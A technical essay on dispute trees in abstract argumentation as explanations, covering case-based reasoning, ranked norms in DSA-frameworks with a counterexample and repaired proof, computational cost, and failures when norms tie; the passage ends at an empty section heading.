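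One good tree is enough to prove acceptance, but proving rejection requires covering every possible reply. Dung and colleagues distinguish the tree from the space a program searches to find it. The search space contains all the replies, including those that fail, while the tree contains only one successful reply to each attack. Dung and Thang argue in *A Unified Framework for Representation and Development of Dialectical Proof Procedures in Argumentation* that the soundness of a dispute procedure depends on the opponent's moves and its completeness on the proponent's. A procedure may accept an argument that has no defence if it overlooks an attack, or miss a defence that exists if it overlooks a reply.

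One way to cover all the replies is to swap the roles and build a tree for the attacker *b*. The proponent of *b* then has to answer both *c* and *d*. Since *e* answers *c* but nothing answers *d*, *b* fails. If *d* were missing from the framework, *b* ← *c* ← *e* would be a finite admissible tree, which would prove that *b* is accepted and *a* is therefore rejected. In a finite framework without cycles, this method always works because every rejected argument has an accepted attacker.

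Čyras, Fan and colleagues describe trees that use this swap to explain why something is *not* a conclusion. In their example, Mary has broken down in a car that is not registered to her, which is a reason to deny her breakdown cover. The tree starts with that reason as the opponent's first move. The proponent replies that Mary was in the car when it broke down, and nothing attacks the reply.

### From proofs to explanations

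A proof only has to be correct, but an explanation should also leave out what doesn't matter. Fan and Toni (2015), in *On Computing Explanations in Argumentation*, illustrate this with someone choosing where to stay in London. The arguments are:

- *A*: Choose the student accommodation.
- *B*: Why not the John Howard Hotel?
- *C*: Why not the Ritz?
- *D*: The John Howard is not quiet.
- *E*: Neither hotel is cheap.
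- *F*: The Ritz is fully booked.
- *G*: London has good public transport.

*B* and *C* attack *A*. *D* attacks *B*, *F* attacks *C*, and *E* attacks both. The grounded extension is {*A*, *D*, *E*, *F*, *G*}, but *G*, good public transport, has nothing to do with choosing the student accommodation over the hotels. "*A* is in the extension" is therefore a poor answer to "why *A*?". Borg and Bex (2024) also discuss this point.

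Fan and Toni's solution is *related admissibility*. A set of arguments is related admissible if it is admissible and all its members help to defend one argument, its topic. An argument helps to defend the topic if it is the topic, attacks one of the topic's attackers, or helps to defend another argument that does so. This definition excludes *G*. The defence set of an admissible dispute tree always qualifies, because every argument the proponent uses helps to defend the root. Dung and colleagues designed the tree for a search algorithm, but it also selects the relevant arguments.

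However, it does not select a unique set of them. The proponent can answer *B* with *D* or *E*, and *C* with *E* or *F*, which makes four trees. Fan and Toni call the set of all admissible trees for an argument its *dispute forest*, and use it to compute explanations of different sizes. An explanation is *compact* if removing any one argument would break the defence. The two compact explanations here are {*A*, *E*}, "neither hotel is cheap", and {*A*, *D*, *F*}, "the John Howard is not quiet and the Ritz is full". The *verbose* explanation {*A*, *D*, *E*, *F*} includes every relevant reason.

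To find compact explanations, a program looks for trees whose defence set doesn't contain another tree's defence set. For verbose ones, it merges as many trees as it can without making any argument both a proponent move and an opponent move. When two defenders attack each other, there can be several verbose explanations, each containing only one of them. *On Computing Explanations in Abstract Argumentation*, a shorter 2014 paper by Fan and Toni, had already set out both versions.

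The number of trees in a forest grows quickly with the number of attacks. Ten attacks with two possible replies each give 1,024 trees, so a system has to choose among them. The choice matters to the person who asks, because someone who doesn't care about money would learn little from {*A*, *E*}, even though it is the shortest explanation.

Fan and Toni's *On Explanations for Non-Acceptable Arguments* explains a rejected argument by identifying a minimal set of arguments, or of attacks, whose removal would make it acceptable. The asymmetry between acceptance and rejection matters here too, because a single tree can miss a minimal explanation. In one of their examples, *b* attacks *a*, and both *c* and *d* attack *b*. *e* attacks *c* and *d*, while *f* attacks only *c*. From the tree that replies to *b* with *c*, it seems that one must remove either *b* or both *e* and *f*. But removing *e*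 alone is enough, because *d* can then defeat *b*, and this is visible only in the tree that replies with *d*. Fan and Toni's method therefore compares the results from all the trees for *a*.

Removing an argument can also differ from removing an attack. Suppose *b* and *c* attack each other and both attack *a*. Making *a* acceptable by removing arguments requires removing both *b* and *c*. Deleting just the attack from *c* to *a* also works, because *b* is then the only attacker of *a*, and *c* defends *a* by attacking *b*.

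### Past cases as arguments

Čyras, Satoh and Toni apply dispute trees to case-based reasoning, in which a system decides a new case based on similar past ones. Each past case is a set of factors with a positive or negative outcome. A default case, which has no factors, has the outcome the system assumes unless past cases support the opposite one.

A past case attacks another case, or the default, under three conditions:

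- The two outcomes differ.
- The attacker has all the other case's factors and at least one more.
- No case with the attacker's outcome lies between the two in specificity.

More specific past cases attack less specific ones, so there are no cycles among them. Similarly, in the framework for ranked norms, arguments with more facts attack those with fewer. The new case, whose outcome is unknown, attacks every past case that has a factor it lacks, which excludes unsuitable precedents. If the default case is in the grounded extension, the system gives the new case the default outcome. Otherwise, it gives the opposite outcome.

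In their example, Bob wants to rent out a room for £800 to £900 a month. The room is small and has an en-suite bathroom, and it is in an open-plan flat in a building with a gym. By default, the price is reasonable. The system knows of three kinds of lodging:

- Small rooms went for a different price.
- Small rooms with an en-suite went for £800 to £900.
- Small rooms in an open-plan flat also went for £800 to £900.

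The second and third cases both attack the first, so the default stands. One admissible tree starts with the claim that the price is reasonable. The objection is that small rooms go for less, and the reply is that an en-suite makes up for the size. Another tree uses the open-plan flat instead of the en-suite. Either tree is a complete explanation of why Bob can ask for the price he has in mind.

The verdict changes if there is a fourth case, in which a small en-suite room in an open-plan flat went for a different price. This case attacks both of the cases that helped Bob, and nothing attacks it. Čyras, Satoh and Toni accept any maximal tree for the default case as an explanation of the new verdict. In one such tree, the en-suite case is the reply to "small", and the fourth case defeats that reply. Bob could still wonder whether the open-plan case would have been a better reply, which a different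 tree covers. The single tree therefore illustrates the rejection without proving it, but the verdict is safe because the system took it from the grounded extension.

A dispute tree can also hint at how to get a different result. Alice wants more than £900 for a small en-suite room. The system rejects this price because of a past case with an en-suite, although another small en-suite room, which had high-speed internet, did reach it. In the tree, the proponent cites that room in reply, but Alice's case defeats the reply because her room has no high-speed internet. Alice can see from this that installing high-speed internet would help.

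Some trees contain cases that share no factor with the new case and appear only to be ruled out by it. Čyras, Satoh and Toni define *lean* explanations, which omit these cases.

The choice of default can affect the outcome. Suppose the new case has factors A, B and C, a past case with only A was positive, and a past case with only B was negative. Neither past case is more specific than the other, so they don't attack each other. If the default is negative, the positive case attacks it and no past case attacks the positive case in turn, so the outcome is positive. If the default is positive, the negative case attacks it in the same way, so the outcome is again the opposite of the default. Čyras, Satoh and Toni describe this as a burden of proof on the proponent, who must find at least one line of defence for the default. They also show that the default makes no difference when the new case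 has a single nearest past case.

### What a tree implies about other cases

People often use an explanation of one decision to predict others. If a bank refuses credit because of a low income, an applicant will expect it to refuse at a slightly lower income too. Paulino-Passos and Toni (2022), in *On Monotonicity of Dispute Trees as Explanations for Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation*, work out which such expectations a dispute tree supports.

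They use *arbitrated* dispute trees, an earlier variant that labels moves as winning or losing instead of assigning them to a proponent and an opponent. A winning move has all its attackers below it, and they all lose. A losing move has exactly one winning attacker below it. This removes the asymmetry, because the tree still covers every reply when the root loses. For Bob's rejected price, the root loses to "small". Both cases that could have helped him appear below "small", and each loses to the fourth case.

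In their credit example, the default applicant is 30 years old, earns £25,000 a year and gets no credit. A past case is relevant to a new applicant if its age and income both lie between those of the default and those of the applicant. A 90-year-old who earns £200,000 gets credit, and the tree that explains this has a single branch:

| Past case (age, income) | Outcome | Status in the tree |
|---|---|---|
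| 30, £25,000 (default) | refused | loses |
| 40, £30,000 | granted | wins |
| 60, £42,000 | refused | loses |
| 86, £150,000 | granted | wins |

Suppose a 50-year-old who earns £50,000 now applies. The cases of the applicants aged 60 and 86 are irrelevant to this one, and the last relevant case in the branch, that of the 40-year-old, is a winning one. Paulino-Passos and Toni prove that the verdict must then be the same as before, so this applicant also gets credit. This is because the tree already lists every attacker of the winning case, and the new applicant's own case defeats the irrelevant ones. If a tree has several branches, the proof requires the last relevant case in every branch to be a winning one.

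If the last relevant case in any branch is a losing one, the tree implies nothing. For a 19-year-old who earns £110,000, only the default is relevant, and it loses in this tree. That applicant does get credit, but because of a past case outside the tree, that of a 20-year-old who earned £100,000. If the same applicant were 21, they would be refused, because the 20-year-old's case would no longer be relevant.

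So a tree supports few predictions about other cases, but those it supports are always correct, and seeing more trees never overturns them. Paulino-Passos and Toni contrast this with counterfactual explanations, which name a change that would reverse the decision. Suppose a 50-year-old with £50,000 gets credit, and the system adds that a 75-year-old with £43,000 would not. The system may also refuse a 65-year-old with £45,000, even though a reader could reasonably infer from the explanation that this smaller change would make no difference. They leave open how often trees can be reused in practice.

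### What the moves mean

A dispute tree shows whole arguments and the attacks between them, but not how anyone built those arguments. Dung and colleagues also define *concrete* dispute trees, whose nodes are steps in building an argument. In these trees, the proponent can attack an assumption before the opponent has finished the argument that relies on it, so one reply may counter many attacks. But the proponent may also reply unnecessarily to an argument that the opponent could never have completed. Ho and Schlobach (2025), in *Dialogue-based Explanations for Logical Reasoning using Structured Argumentation*, argue that existing explanations of reasoning with contradictory information often lack critical information or cannot properly express conflicts among more than two pieces of information.

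Prakken and Ratsma, in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, also object that exactly how the case-based trees explain an outcome remains "somewhat implicit". Bob can see that the en-suite case attacks the small-room case, but the arrow shows only that one case has more factors and a different outcome, not why an en-suite should make up for a small room. The trees also ignore which side a factor favours. If a past case had the same outcome as the new one despite an extra factor against that outcome, it would be an especially strong precedent. But the new case lacks that factor, so it attacks the precedent and removes it from consideration.

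Prakken and Ratsma address this by giving each kind of move a definite meaning, taken from the way lawyers argue about precedents. The proponent starts by citing a past case with the same outcome. The opponent can point to a favourable factor that the new case lacks or an unfavourable one that it adds, or can cite a counterexample. The proponent can then play down a difference by arguing that one factor substitutes for another or cancels it out. Prakken and Ratsma define each of these replies as an operation that edits the precedent.

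Their example concerns trade secrets. In the precedent, the plaintiff won:

- **For the plaintiff:** the defendant had deceived the plaintiff, and the plaintiff had taken security measures.
- **For the defendant:** the information was available elsewhere, and the plaintiff had disclosed it to outsiders.

In the new case, the defendant had bribed an employee instead of deceiving the plaintiff, and the information was not available elsewhere, but the product could be reverse-engineered. The opponent points out both differences. The proponent replies that bribery and deception are both questionable ways to get a secret, and that in both cases people could get the information by other means. Replacing "deceived" with "bribed" and "available elsewhere" with "reverse-engineerable" makes the precedent match the new case exactly. The outcome then follows if one accepts the two substitutions, so a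 reader who disagrees with it knows to dispute one of them.

This makes the explanation clearer, but it changes what a winning tree proves. Prakken and Ratsma want to justify the output of a machine-learning system whose workings they cannot inspect, so they start from its decision and look for a defence. They show that the proponent can always win if there is a suitable precedent to cite and their model supplies a reply to every difference. A reply can simply claim that a difference doesn't matter. The proponent can therefore win even when the precedents require the opposite outcome, though the tree then shows this conflict. In Čyras, Satoh and Toni's system, an admissible tree proves that the default outcome follows from the past cases. A winning tree in Prakken and Ratsma's model establishes only which assumptions would justify the decision, and the user must judge whether those assumptions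 are reasonable.

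## A dispute tree for an overridden norm

A dispute tree is built from arguments and attacks, but a constraint hierarchy contains only norms and their ranks. Fungwacharakorn and colleagues connect the two with a *derivation state argumentation framework*, or DSA-framework. Each argument in it represents what all the norms together imply given only some of the facts, rather than representing a single norm. An argument with more facts can then attack one with fewer.

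### Arguments from partial knowledge

Take a consequence ψ, such as "overtake", a sub-base δ and a set of facts π. The *derivation state* of ψ is one of four symbols:

- **+** if δ and π, together with the background theory, imply ψ
- **−** if they imply ¬ψ
- **n** if they imply neither
- **⊥** if they contradict one another

A *DS-argument* is a triple ⟨δ, π, σ⟩, where π is a (possibly empty) subset of the full situation Π, δ is a best sub-base consistent with π, and σ is the resulting state. Because δ must be consistent with π, σ is never ⊥.

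In the overtaking case, the facts are again *p* (danger zone) and *q* (obstructed), and the consequence is *r* (overtake). The full situation is Π = {p, q}, which has four subsets. Each subset has a single best sub-base, so there are four DS-arguments:

| Facts π | Best sub-base δ | Norm dropped | State of *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | δ₀ | none | − |
| {p} | δ₀ | none | − |
| {q} | δ₁ | the general ban | + |
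| {p, q} | δ₂ | the obstruction rule | − |

The driver reasons from the third row and the system from the fourth.

### When one argument attacks another

A DS-argument ⟨δ, π, σ⟩ attacks another, ⟨δ′, π′, σ′⟩, if three conditions hold:

1. The states σ and σ′ differ.
2. π contains every fact in π′ and at least one more.
3. No DS-argument with the attacker's state σ has a set of facts strictly between π′ and π.

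Fungwacharakorn and colleagues adapt these conditions from the case-based system of Čyras and colleagues, replacing outcomes with states and factors with facts. The arguments in that system are recorded past cases, whereas a DSA-framework has at least one argument for every combination of the known facts, even if no one has ever faced that combination.

There are five ways to pair a set of facts with a larger set that contains it. In three of these pairs, both arguments have the state −, so neither attacks the other. In the other two, the argument for {q} attacks the argument for ∅, and the argument for {p, q} attacks the argument for {q}. The argument for {p} is not involved in any attack.

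The third condition keeps irrelevant facts out of the dispute. Suppose the system also records that the other car is red. There is now an argument for "obstructed and red", which has the state + and more facts than the argument for ∅. Without the third condition, this argument would attack the one for ∅, and the opponent would have to object a second time, mentioning the colour. The condition rules out this attack because the argument for "obstructed" alone already has the state + and lies between the two.

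### The two overtaking trees

The tree that explains why overtaking is forbidden when Π = {p, q} has one branch with three moves:

| Player | Argument | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Proponent | ⟨δ₀, ∅, −⟩ | Drivers generally should not overtake. |
| Opponent | ⟨δ₁, {q}, +⟩ | But this car appears obstructed, so they should. |
| Proponent | ⟨δ₂, {p, q}, −⟩ | But it is also in a danger zone, so they still should not. |

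The proponent answers the only attack, and no argument is used by both players, so the tree is admissible. The tree is also finite, so its root is in the grounded extension. Nothing can attack the last move because it already uses every known fact.

If the car is obstructed but not known to be in a danger zone, then Π = {q}, only two arguments remain, and the tree is ∅ (−) ← {q} (+). The proponent again starts with the general ban, the opponent points to the obstruction, and the proponent has no reply. This tree is maximal but not admissible, and it explains why overtaking is obligatory. Unlike some maximal trees, it proves that its root is rejected, because the proponent had no choice of replies.

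The proponent argues for the system's verdict in one of these trees and against it in the other, because the proponent always defends the starting point, which is what the norms imply before anyone considers the facts. A person who sees the second tree without knowing this could easily think that the system's verdict is a ban on overtaking.

If the norms imply nothing about ψ when no facts are given, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues start a separate tree from each argument with state + or − that attacks the neutral one. For example, if we delete the general ban from the road rules, the argument for ∅ has state n, and the arguments {p} (−) and {q} (+) attack it. The explanation of "forbidden" at {p, q} then consists of two trees. One is the single move "the car is in a danger zone, so do not overtake", which nobody opposes. The other is {q} (+) ← {p, q} (−), in which the proponent argues for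 overtaking and loses.

In general, the explanation of an obligation contains an admissible tree for every starting argument with the state + and a maximal tree for every starting argument with the state −. For a prohibition, + and − change places.

### Local optimality and the existence theorem

Fungwacharakorn and colleagues prove that such an explanation exists under a condition they call *local optimality*. It requires that the sub-bases be ranked by the local preference and that every maximal consistent subset of the combined norms and facts be *decisive*, meaning that it implies either ψ or ¬ψ. A maximal consistent subset contains no contradiction, but adding any other norm or fact would create one. It may leave out facts as well as norms.

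The overtaking case satisfies both parts. Its three norms and two facts have four maximal consistent subsets:

- {p, q, p → ¬r, ¬r}, which implies ¬r
- {p, p → ¬r, q → r, ¬r}, which implies ¬r
- {p, q, q → r}, which implies *r*
- {q, p → ¬r, q → r}, which implies *r*

The theorem states that if a consequence is obligatory or forbidden and the hierarchy is locally optimal for it, there is an explanation of why. The converse is false, because when conflicting norms have equal rank, there can be an "explanation" for a verdict that does not hold.

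The published proof depends on the false claim that, for a locally optimal obligation, neutral arguments (those with the state n) never attack anything. If the claim were true, only an argument with the state − could attack one with the state +, and the rest of the proof would need to show that each such attack has an answer.

### A uniform on leave

The following hierarchy is a counterexample:

H = ⟨{q → ¬a, s → r}, {a}, {a → r}⟩

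Here *q* means "on leave", *s* means "at a ceremony", *a* means "on duty" and *r* means "wear uniform". The two norms at the top level say that people on leave must not be on duty and that people at a ceremony must wear uniform. The next level requires people to be on duty, and the lowest requires anyone on duty to wear uniform.

Now take an officer who is on leave and attends a ceremony, so that Π = {q, s}. There are again four DS-arguments:

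| Facts π | Norm dropped | State of *r* | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | none | + | *a* and a → r give *r* |
| {q} | *a* | n | leave rules out duty, and nothing else bears on the uniform |
| {s} | none | + | s → r gives *r* |
| {q, s} | *a* | + | s → r gives *r* |

Wearing a uniform is obligatory, because the only best sub-base for {q, s} implies it. The hierarchy is also locally optimal for *r*. The only contradiction among the four norms and two facts is between *q*, q → ¬a and *a*. Every maximal consistent subset therefore leaves out exactly one of those three and keeps both *s* and s → r, which together imply *r*.

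But the neutral argument for {q} attacks the argument for ∅, which contradicts the claim. The attack holds because their states differ, {q} has one more fact than ∅, and no set lies between them.

The proof of the claim fails where it compares the norms that survive in the two arguments. It assumes that some norm missing from the neutral argument would imply ψ on its own, given the smaller set of facts, and that this norm could be put back without a contradiction. The only norm missing here is *a*, "be on duty". It does not imply wearing a uniform on its own, because that also requires a → r. Putting it back would also cause a contradiction, because the officer is on leave.

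A valid explanation still exists: ∅ (+) ← {q} (n) ← {q, s} (+). The proponent says the officer should wear a uniform, because officers ought to be on duty and people on duty wear one. The opponent replies that this officer is on leave, so that reason no longer holds. The proponent answers that the officer is at a ceremony, which requires a uniform anyway.

The opponent makes a kind of move that does not occur in the overtaking trees. The opponent argues only that nothing so far requires the uniform, not that the officer should leave it at home. A program that turned trees into sentences and assumed that neutral arguments never attack could not express this move.

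### Repairing the proof

The theorem holds despite the counterexample, even without local optimality. If ψ is obligatory in a situation Π with finitely many facts, then every argument with the state + is accepted, and every other argument is rejected because an accepted argument attacks it.

One can show this by starting from the arguments that use all the facts and working down to those that use none.

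ψ is obligatory, which means that every best sub-base for Π implies ψ. Every argument that uses all the facts in Π therefore has the state +. No argument uses more facts, so nothing attacks these arguments and they are accepted.

**Fewer facts, state − or n.** Take an argument *X* with the state − or n, and assume the result holds for all arguments with more facts. Some of those have the state +, since the arguments for Π do. Among the arguments with the state + whose facts strictly include *X*'s, pick one with as few facts as possible. It attacks *X* because its state differs from *X*'s, it has more facts, and no other argument with the state + lies between them. By assumption it is accepted, since it has the state +, so *X* is rejected.

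**Fewer facts, state +** Let *X* have the state +. Any attacker of *X* has the state − or n and more facts than *X*, so we already know that an accepted argument attacks that attacker. The accepted arguments defend *X* against every attack, so *X* is accepted too.

This covers every set of facts down to ∅. For a prohibition, one exchanges + and −.

The explanation follows from the general results about dispute trees. Every starting argument with the state + is accepted and so has an admissible tree. Every starting argument with the state − has a maximal tree, in which the opponent always has the last argument on at least one branch. If the argument for ∅ is neutral, the second step of the proof shows that some argument with the state + attacks it, so there is always at least one tree to start.

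The proof also shows, though the original theorem does not state it, that when ψ is obligatory and the framework has no cycles, the proponent of an admissible tree never has to argue for anything except the obligation, however many objections there are. This is because the proponent uses only accepted arguments, which all have the state + when ψ is obligatory.

Dropping local optimality matters in practice because the condition excludes some ordinary cases. The holiday cottage regulations say that there must be no fence (¬f), and that if there is a fence it must be white (f → w). Suppose there is a fence, so that Π = {f}. The two norms alone form a maximal consistent subset, since adding f would contradict ¬f, and they imply nothing about the colour. The duty to have a white fence is therefore not locally optimal, so the published theorem does not cover it, but the repaired proof does. The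 explanation is the single move "there is a fence, so it must be white".

But the tree does not show that the owner has violated the ban on fences. The best sub-base excludes the ban because the fact *f* contradicts it. An owner who reads the tree could conclude that the fence is fine as long as it is white.

### Where the ranking goes

The three conditions for attack compare the states and facts of two arguments without using the ranking, and the repaired proof doesn't use it either. The ranking matters only earlier, when a program selects the best sub-base for each set of facts.

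Fungwacharakorn and colleagues prove that an attacking argument's sub-base is never better than its target's, although one might expect the attacker to keep the more important norms. A sub-base that is consistent with more facts is also consistent with fewer, so if the attacker's were better, the target would have used it too. In the overtaking tree, the moves go from δ₀ to δ₁ to δ₂, each ranked below the one before, and the last argument wins because it takes account of more facts.

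As a result, a tree can look the same whether a norm wins by rank or by specificity. Replace the danger-zone rule p → ¬r with (p ∧ q) → ¬r, "if the other car is in a danger zone and appears obstructed, do not overtake". Unlike the original, the new rule is an exception by specificity to the obstruction rule. Going through the four sets of facts again gives the same results as before:

| Facts | State with p → ¬r | State with (p ∧ q) → ¬r | Norm dropped in both |
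|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | − | − | none |
| {p} | − | − | none |
| {q} | + | + | the general ban |
| {p, q} | − | − | the obstruction rule |

The attacks, the tree and the three lines of dialogue are therefore identical too. A driver who reads them cannot tell whether the authorities ranked danger above delay or wrote an exception into the obstruction rule. The difference matters because the driver could dispute a ranking, but if there is an exception, could dispute only whether it fits this car.

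A method that computes an order from the content of rules shows how different the two hierarchies are. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) describes Lehmann's method, which orders conditionals by how normal the circumstances are in which they apply. A conditional is exceptional for a set if the whole set, read as ordinary "if … then" formulas, implies that the conditional's condition is false. The method collects the exceptional conditionals, tests them again as a set of their own, and repeats this until the set stops changing.

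One can also run this method on the road rules and place the most exceptional ones on top:

- **With (p ∧ q) → ¬r:** The general ban and the obstruction rule together imply that no car is obstructed. Both the obstruction rule and the new rule are therefore exceptional. In the next round, these two imply that no car is both obstructed and in a danger zone, so only the new rule is still exceptional. The resulting order is the new rule, then the obstruction rule, then the general ban, which is the order the road rules already have.
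- **With p → ¬r:** The obstruction rule is exceptional as before. The danger-zone rule is not, because it agrees with the general ban and nothing rules out its condition. The obstruction rule now comes out on top, and overtaking in a danger zone becomes obligatory.

The dialogue is the same for both sets of rules, but the verdict "do not overtake" follows from the content of the rewritten rules, whereas somebody had to decide on it under the original ones.

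### Overrides that never appear

Suppose a system uses the second of these orders, which ranks the obstruction rule highest. Given Π = {p, q}, it tells the driver to overtake, overriding the danger-zone rule. A worried driver would surely ask why they should overtake *even though the car is in a danger zone*.

The dispute tree shows why the general ban on overtaking was overridden, but not why the danger-zone rule was. The tree is ∅ (−) ← {q} (+), which means that drivers generally should not overtake, but this car appears obstructed, so they should. The argument for {p, q} also has the state +, but it can't attack the root because the argument for {q} has the same state and lies between them. The argument for {p, q} does attack the argument for {p}, but {p} is not part of a tree that starts from ∅.

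A better starting point would be the facts the person already knows. For a driver who knew about the danger zone and expected a ban, this gives {p} (−) ← {p, q} (+), which at least includes the right fact. For the driver in the original example, who knew about the obstruction and expected to overtake, it gives {q} (+) ← {p, q} (−). The DSA-framework contains the arguments for both trees, but an explanation, as defined, always starts from no facts, or from the attacks on a neutral argument that has none.

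When the danger zone is the only known fact (Π = {p}), the same definition produces an explanation that doesn't mention it, even though the most important rule in the hierarchy is only about the danger zone. Both arguments have the state −, there are no attacks, and the tree is the single move "drivers generally should not overtake".

The case-based system that inspired the DSA-framework has a similar problem. *Supported Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning* (2025) calls past cases *spikes* if they contribute nothing to the classification of new ones, and explains that they arise because attacks are restricted to cases with minimal differences. It adds a second relation, *support*, between cases with the same outcome, which includes the spikes in the debate. A similar relation in the DSA-framework could link the argument for {p} to other arguments with the state −, so that the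 driver would learn that the danger zone is a further reason not to overtake.

The order in which the driver learned the facts is also missing. A driver who knew about the danger zone first gets the same three-line dialogue, which describes a change of verdict they never experienced.

### Naming the norm that gave way

Most of what the dialogue omits can be recovered from the DS-arguments, because each contains its surviving norms. Comparing δ₀ with δ₁ shows that the obstruction displaced the general ban. Comparing δ₁ with δ₂ shows that the danger zone displaced the obstruction rule and that the general ban came back.

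This comparison identifies the overridden norm but not the norm that overrode it. After the last move, p → ¬r and ¬r both remain, and both conflict with the obstruction rule, q → r, when the car is obstructed. To find the overriding norm, a program can look for a smallest set of facts and higher-ranked norms that contradicts the overridden one. For q → r, that set is *p*, *q* and p → ¬r. The general ban, ¬r, doesn't qualify because it ranks below q → r.

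The program can then compare the conditions of the two norms. Here *p* is not a special case of *q*, so the danger-zone rule prevailed only because of its rank, and the last line of the dialogue could read: "The car is also in a danger zone. The danger-zone rule ranks above the obstruction rule and overrides it." For the rewritten rule, the line could instead read: "The danger-zone rule is an exception to the obstruction rule." Fungwacharakorn and colleagues do not include this step, but it needs only the hierarchy and the facts.

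Other frameworks require less of this reconstruction. Liao and colleagues allow no redundant norms in their chains, so each argument contains exactly the norms that produce its conclusion. A DS-argument, by contrast, contains every norm that survives, even those its conclusion doesn't depend on. With thirty compatible norms, the argument for "drivers generally should not overtake" would contain all thirty, although only one is needed to reach that conclusion.

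Modgil and Prakken (2018), in *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences*, argue more broadly for stating preferences explicitly instead of encoding them in some other form. They want formal argumentation to resemble the way people argue, and people often appeal to preferences. In their example, one argument concludes that Tweety flies because Tweety is a bird, and another concludes that Tweety does not fly because Tweety is a penguin. The two arguments attack each other, but the second is more specific, which is a reason to prefer it.

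Applied to the road rules, this would produce two arguments that attack each other, one from the obstruction and one from the danger zone, with a stated preference for the second. A driver could see both the conflict and what resolves it. In the DSA-framework, the attack goes only one way from the start, so the extra fact alone appears to settle the matter.

In Modgil and Prakken's account, an argument can also *undercut* another, without relying on a preference, by denying that the other's conclusion follows from its premises. In an example they take from the philosopher John Pollock, an object's looking red is a reason to think it is red. Learning that a red light is shining on it removes that reason without showing that the object is some other colour. No ranking of "red" against "not red" captures this. The neutral argument in the uniform example is similar, because being on leave removes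 the officer's reason to wear uniform but provides no reason against it.

An undercut can express an exception more clearly than a preference does. Modgil and Prakken note that the rule "the step from bird to flying is not valid for penguins" gives the same result as the preference and makes its rationale more explicit. *On resolving conflicts between arguments* (2022) offers the same two options for exceptions in general. One can add a rule with a narrower condition and state that it takes preference, or add a rule that denies the general one in the exceptional circumstances. The rewritten danger-zone rule takes the first option. The second would add a rule that the obstruction rule does not hold for cars in a danger zone.

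Modgil and a co-author at the University of Liverpool represent exceptions to norms by letting arguments attack attacks, and illustrate this with US Supreme Court cases on the Fourth Amendment. In the road example, "danger matters more than delay" could then itself be an argument, which a driver could dispute. Preferences can also be added in other ways. Gould (2024), who works on preferences in case-based argumentation, lists six, which attach preferences to whole arguments, to parts of arguments, to the values those arguments promote or to the attacks between them.

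When one norm overrides another by rank, the ranking decides the outcome. A dialogue that omits the ranking shows which fact changed the verdict but not why that fact could change it. Explicit preferences do make the framework more complicated, and a three-line dialogue is easier to read than one that also includes arguments about the ranking.

### The cost of every subset

A situation with *n* facts has 2ⁿ subsets, and the DSA-framework has at least one argument for each of them. To find the attacks, a program that compares every smaller set with every larger one that contains it must check 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ pairs:

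| Facts in the situation | Sets of facts | Pairs to compare |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 58,025 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 3.5 billion |

These figures are minimums, because a set of facts can have several best sub-bases when norms have equal rank. For example, ten separate conflicts between pairs of equally ranked norms produce 1,024 best sub-bases for a single set of facts, and each one is a DS-argument.

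Every set of facts also requires its own search for the best sub-bases. Cayrol, Lagasquie-Schiex and Schiex (1996), in *Non-monotonic reasoning*, studied how hard such searches are, using the local preference under another name. They classify the question "does every best sub-base imply this formula?" as Π₂ᵖ-complete, and most computer scientists believe such problems are harder than any in NP.

The question is harder than ordinary logical deduction unless each level contains a single norm and every norm consists of *Horn clauses*, which are rules with unnegated conditions and at most one unnegated conclusion. Cayrol and colleagues call this combination unrealistic. The road rules satisfy both restrictions, so they are weak evidence of how the method would perform on a larger set of norms.

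Fungwacharakorn and colleagues discuss the computation needed to find the best sub-bases for one set of facts, but not the number of sets. Čyras and colleagues conjecture that a program can extract a dispute tree from their case-based system in time polynomial in the number of arguments, if the number of factors is fixed. This is reassuring for a system with 500 past cases, which has about 500 arguments, but much less so for the DSA-framework, where the number of arguments doubles with each new fact.

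A program can save some of this work by first discarding facts that no norm or background rule mentions. For example, including the colour of the other car doubles the number of arguments from four to eight without changing the tree. The program could also start from the root and build only the arguments that the tree needs. But the third condition for attack makes this harder, because the program has to establish that no smaller set of facts would support the same objection. Removing facts one at a time until the verdict changes is not a reliable test. In the overtaking case, removing the danger zone from {p, q} eliminates the verdict "do not overtake", but removing the obstruction as well restores it.

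## When no norm outranks the other

In the examples so far, the full set of facts left only one best sub-base. When norms have equal rank, there can be several, and a dispute tree may then justify a verdict that does not hold.

### Two rules on the same level

Fungwacharakorn and colleagues give the simplest example of this failure. They drop the general ban on overtaking and put the other two road rules at the same level, so that H = ⟨{p → ¬r, q → r}⟩. The car is again both in a danger zone and obstructed, so Π = {p, q}. One best sub-base keeps the danger-zone rule and the other keeps the obstruction rule, so overtaking is neither obligatory nor forbidden.

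There are five DS-arguments:

| Facts | Norms kept | State of *r* | Which argument it attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | both | n | none |
| {p} | both | − | the one for ∅ |
| {q} | both | + | the one for ∅ |
| {p, q} | danger-zone rule | − | the one for {q} |
| {p, q} | obstruction rule | + | the one for {p} |

(In their text, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues number the last two sub-bases δ₂ and δ₃, but by their own list they are δ₁ and δ₂.)

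The argument for ∅ is neutral, so the trees start from the two arguments that attack it. In the tree {q} (+) ← {p, q} (−), the proponent argues for overtaking and loses, which counts as explaining why overtaking is forbidden. In the tree {p} (−) ← {p, q} (+), the proponent argues against overtaking and loses, which counts as explaining why overtaking is obligatory.

Each tree contains only one of the two arguments for the full situation. These two arguments cannot attack each other, because an attacker must use more facts than its target. Nothing attacks either of them, so the grounded extension contains both, although their conclusions contradict each other.

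The proponent loses in both trees, but trusting only trees that the proponent wins doesn't solve the problem either. If the general ban goes back on a lower level, so that H = ⟨{p → ¬r, q → r}, {¬r}⟩, the argument for ∅ has the state −, and its tree is ∅ (−) ← {q} (+) ← {p, q} (−). This tree is finite and admissible, and it produces the same three lines of dialogue as when the danger-zone rule ranked highest. With the two rules tied, however, there is a second argument for {p, q}, which keeps only the obstruction rule and has the state +. It does not attack the root, because the argument for {q} has the same state and lies between them, so the driver would get a seemingly sound explanation of a prohibition that does not exist.

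Local optimality offers no protection, since both of these hierarchies satisfy it.

A reliable safeguard is to check, before building any tree, that all the DS-arguments for the full situation have the same state. If that state is + or −, the verdict holds by definition. The program has to consider every best sub-base for Π, not just the first one a solver finds, but it can stop as soon as two of them give different states. It does not need the arguments for smaller sets of facts.

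### Why "not obligatory" is hard to explain

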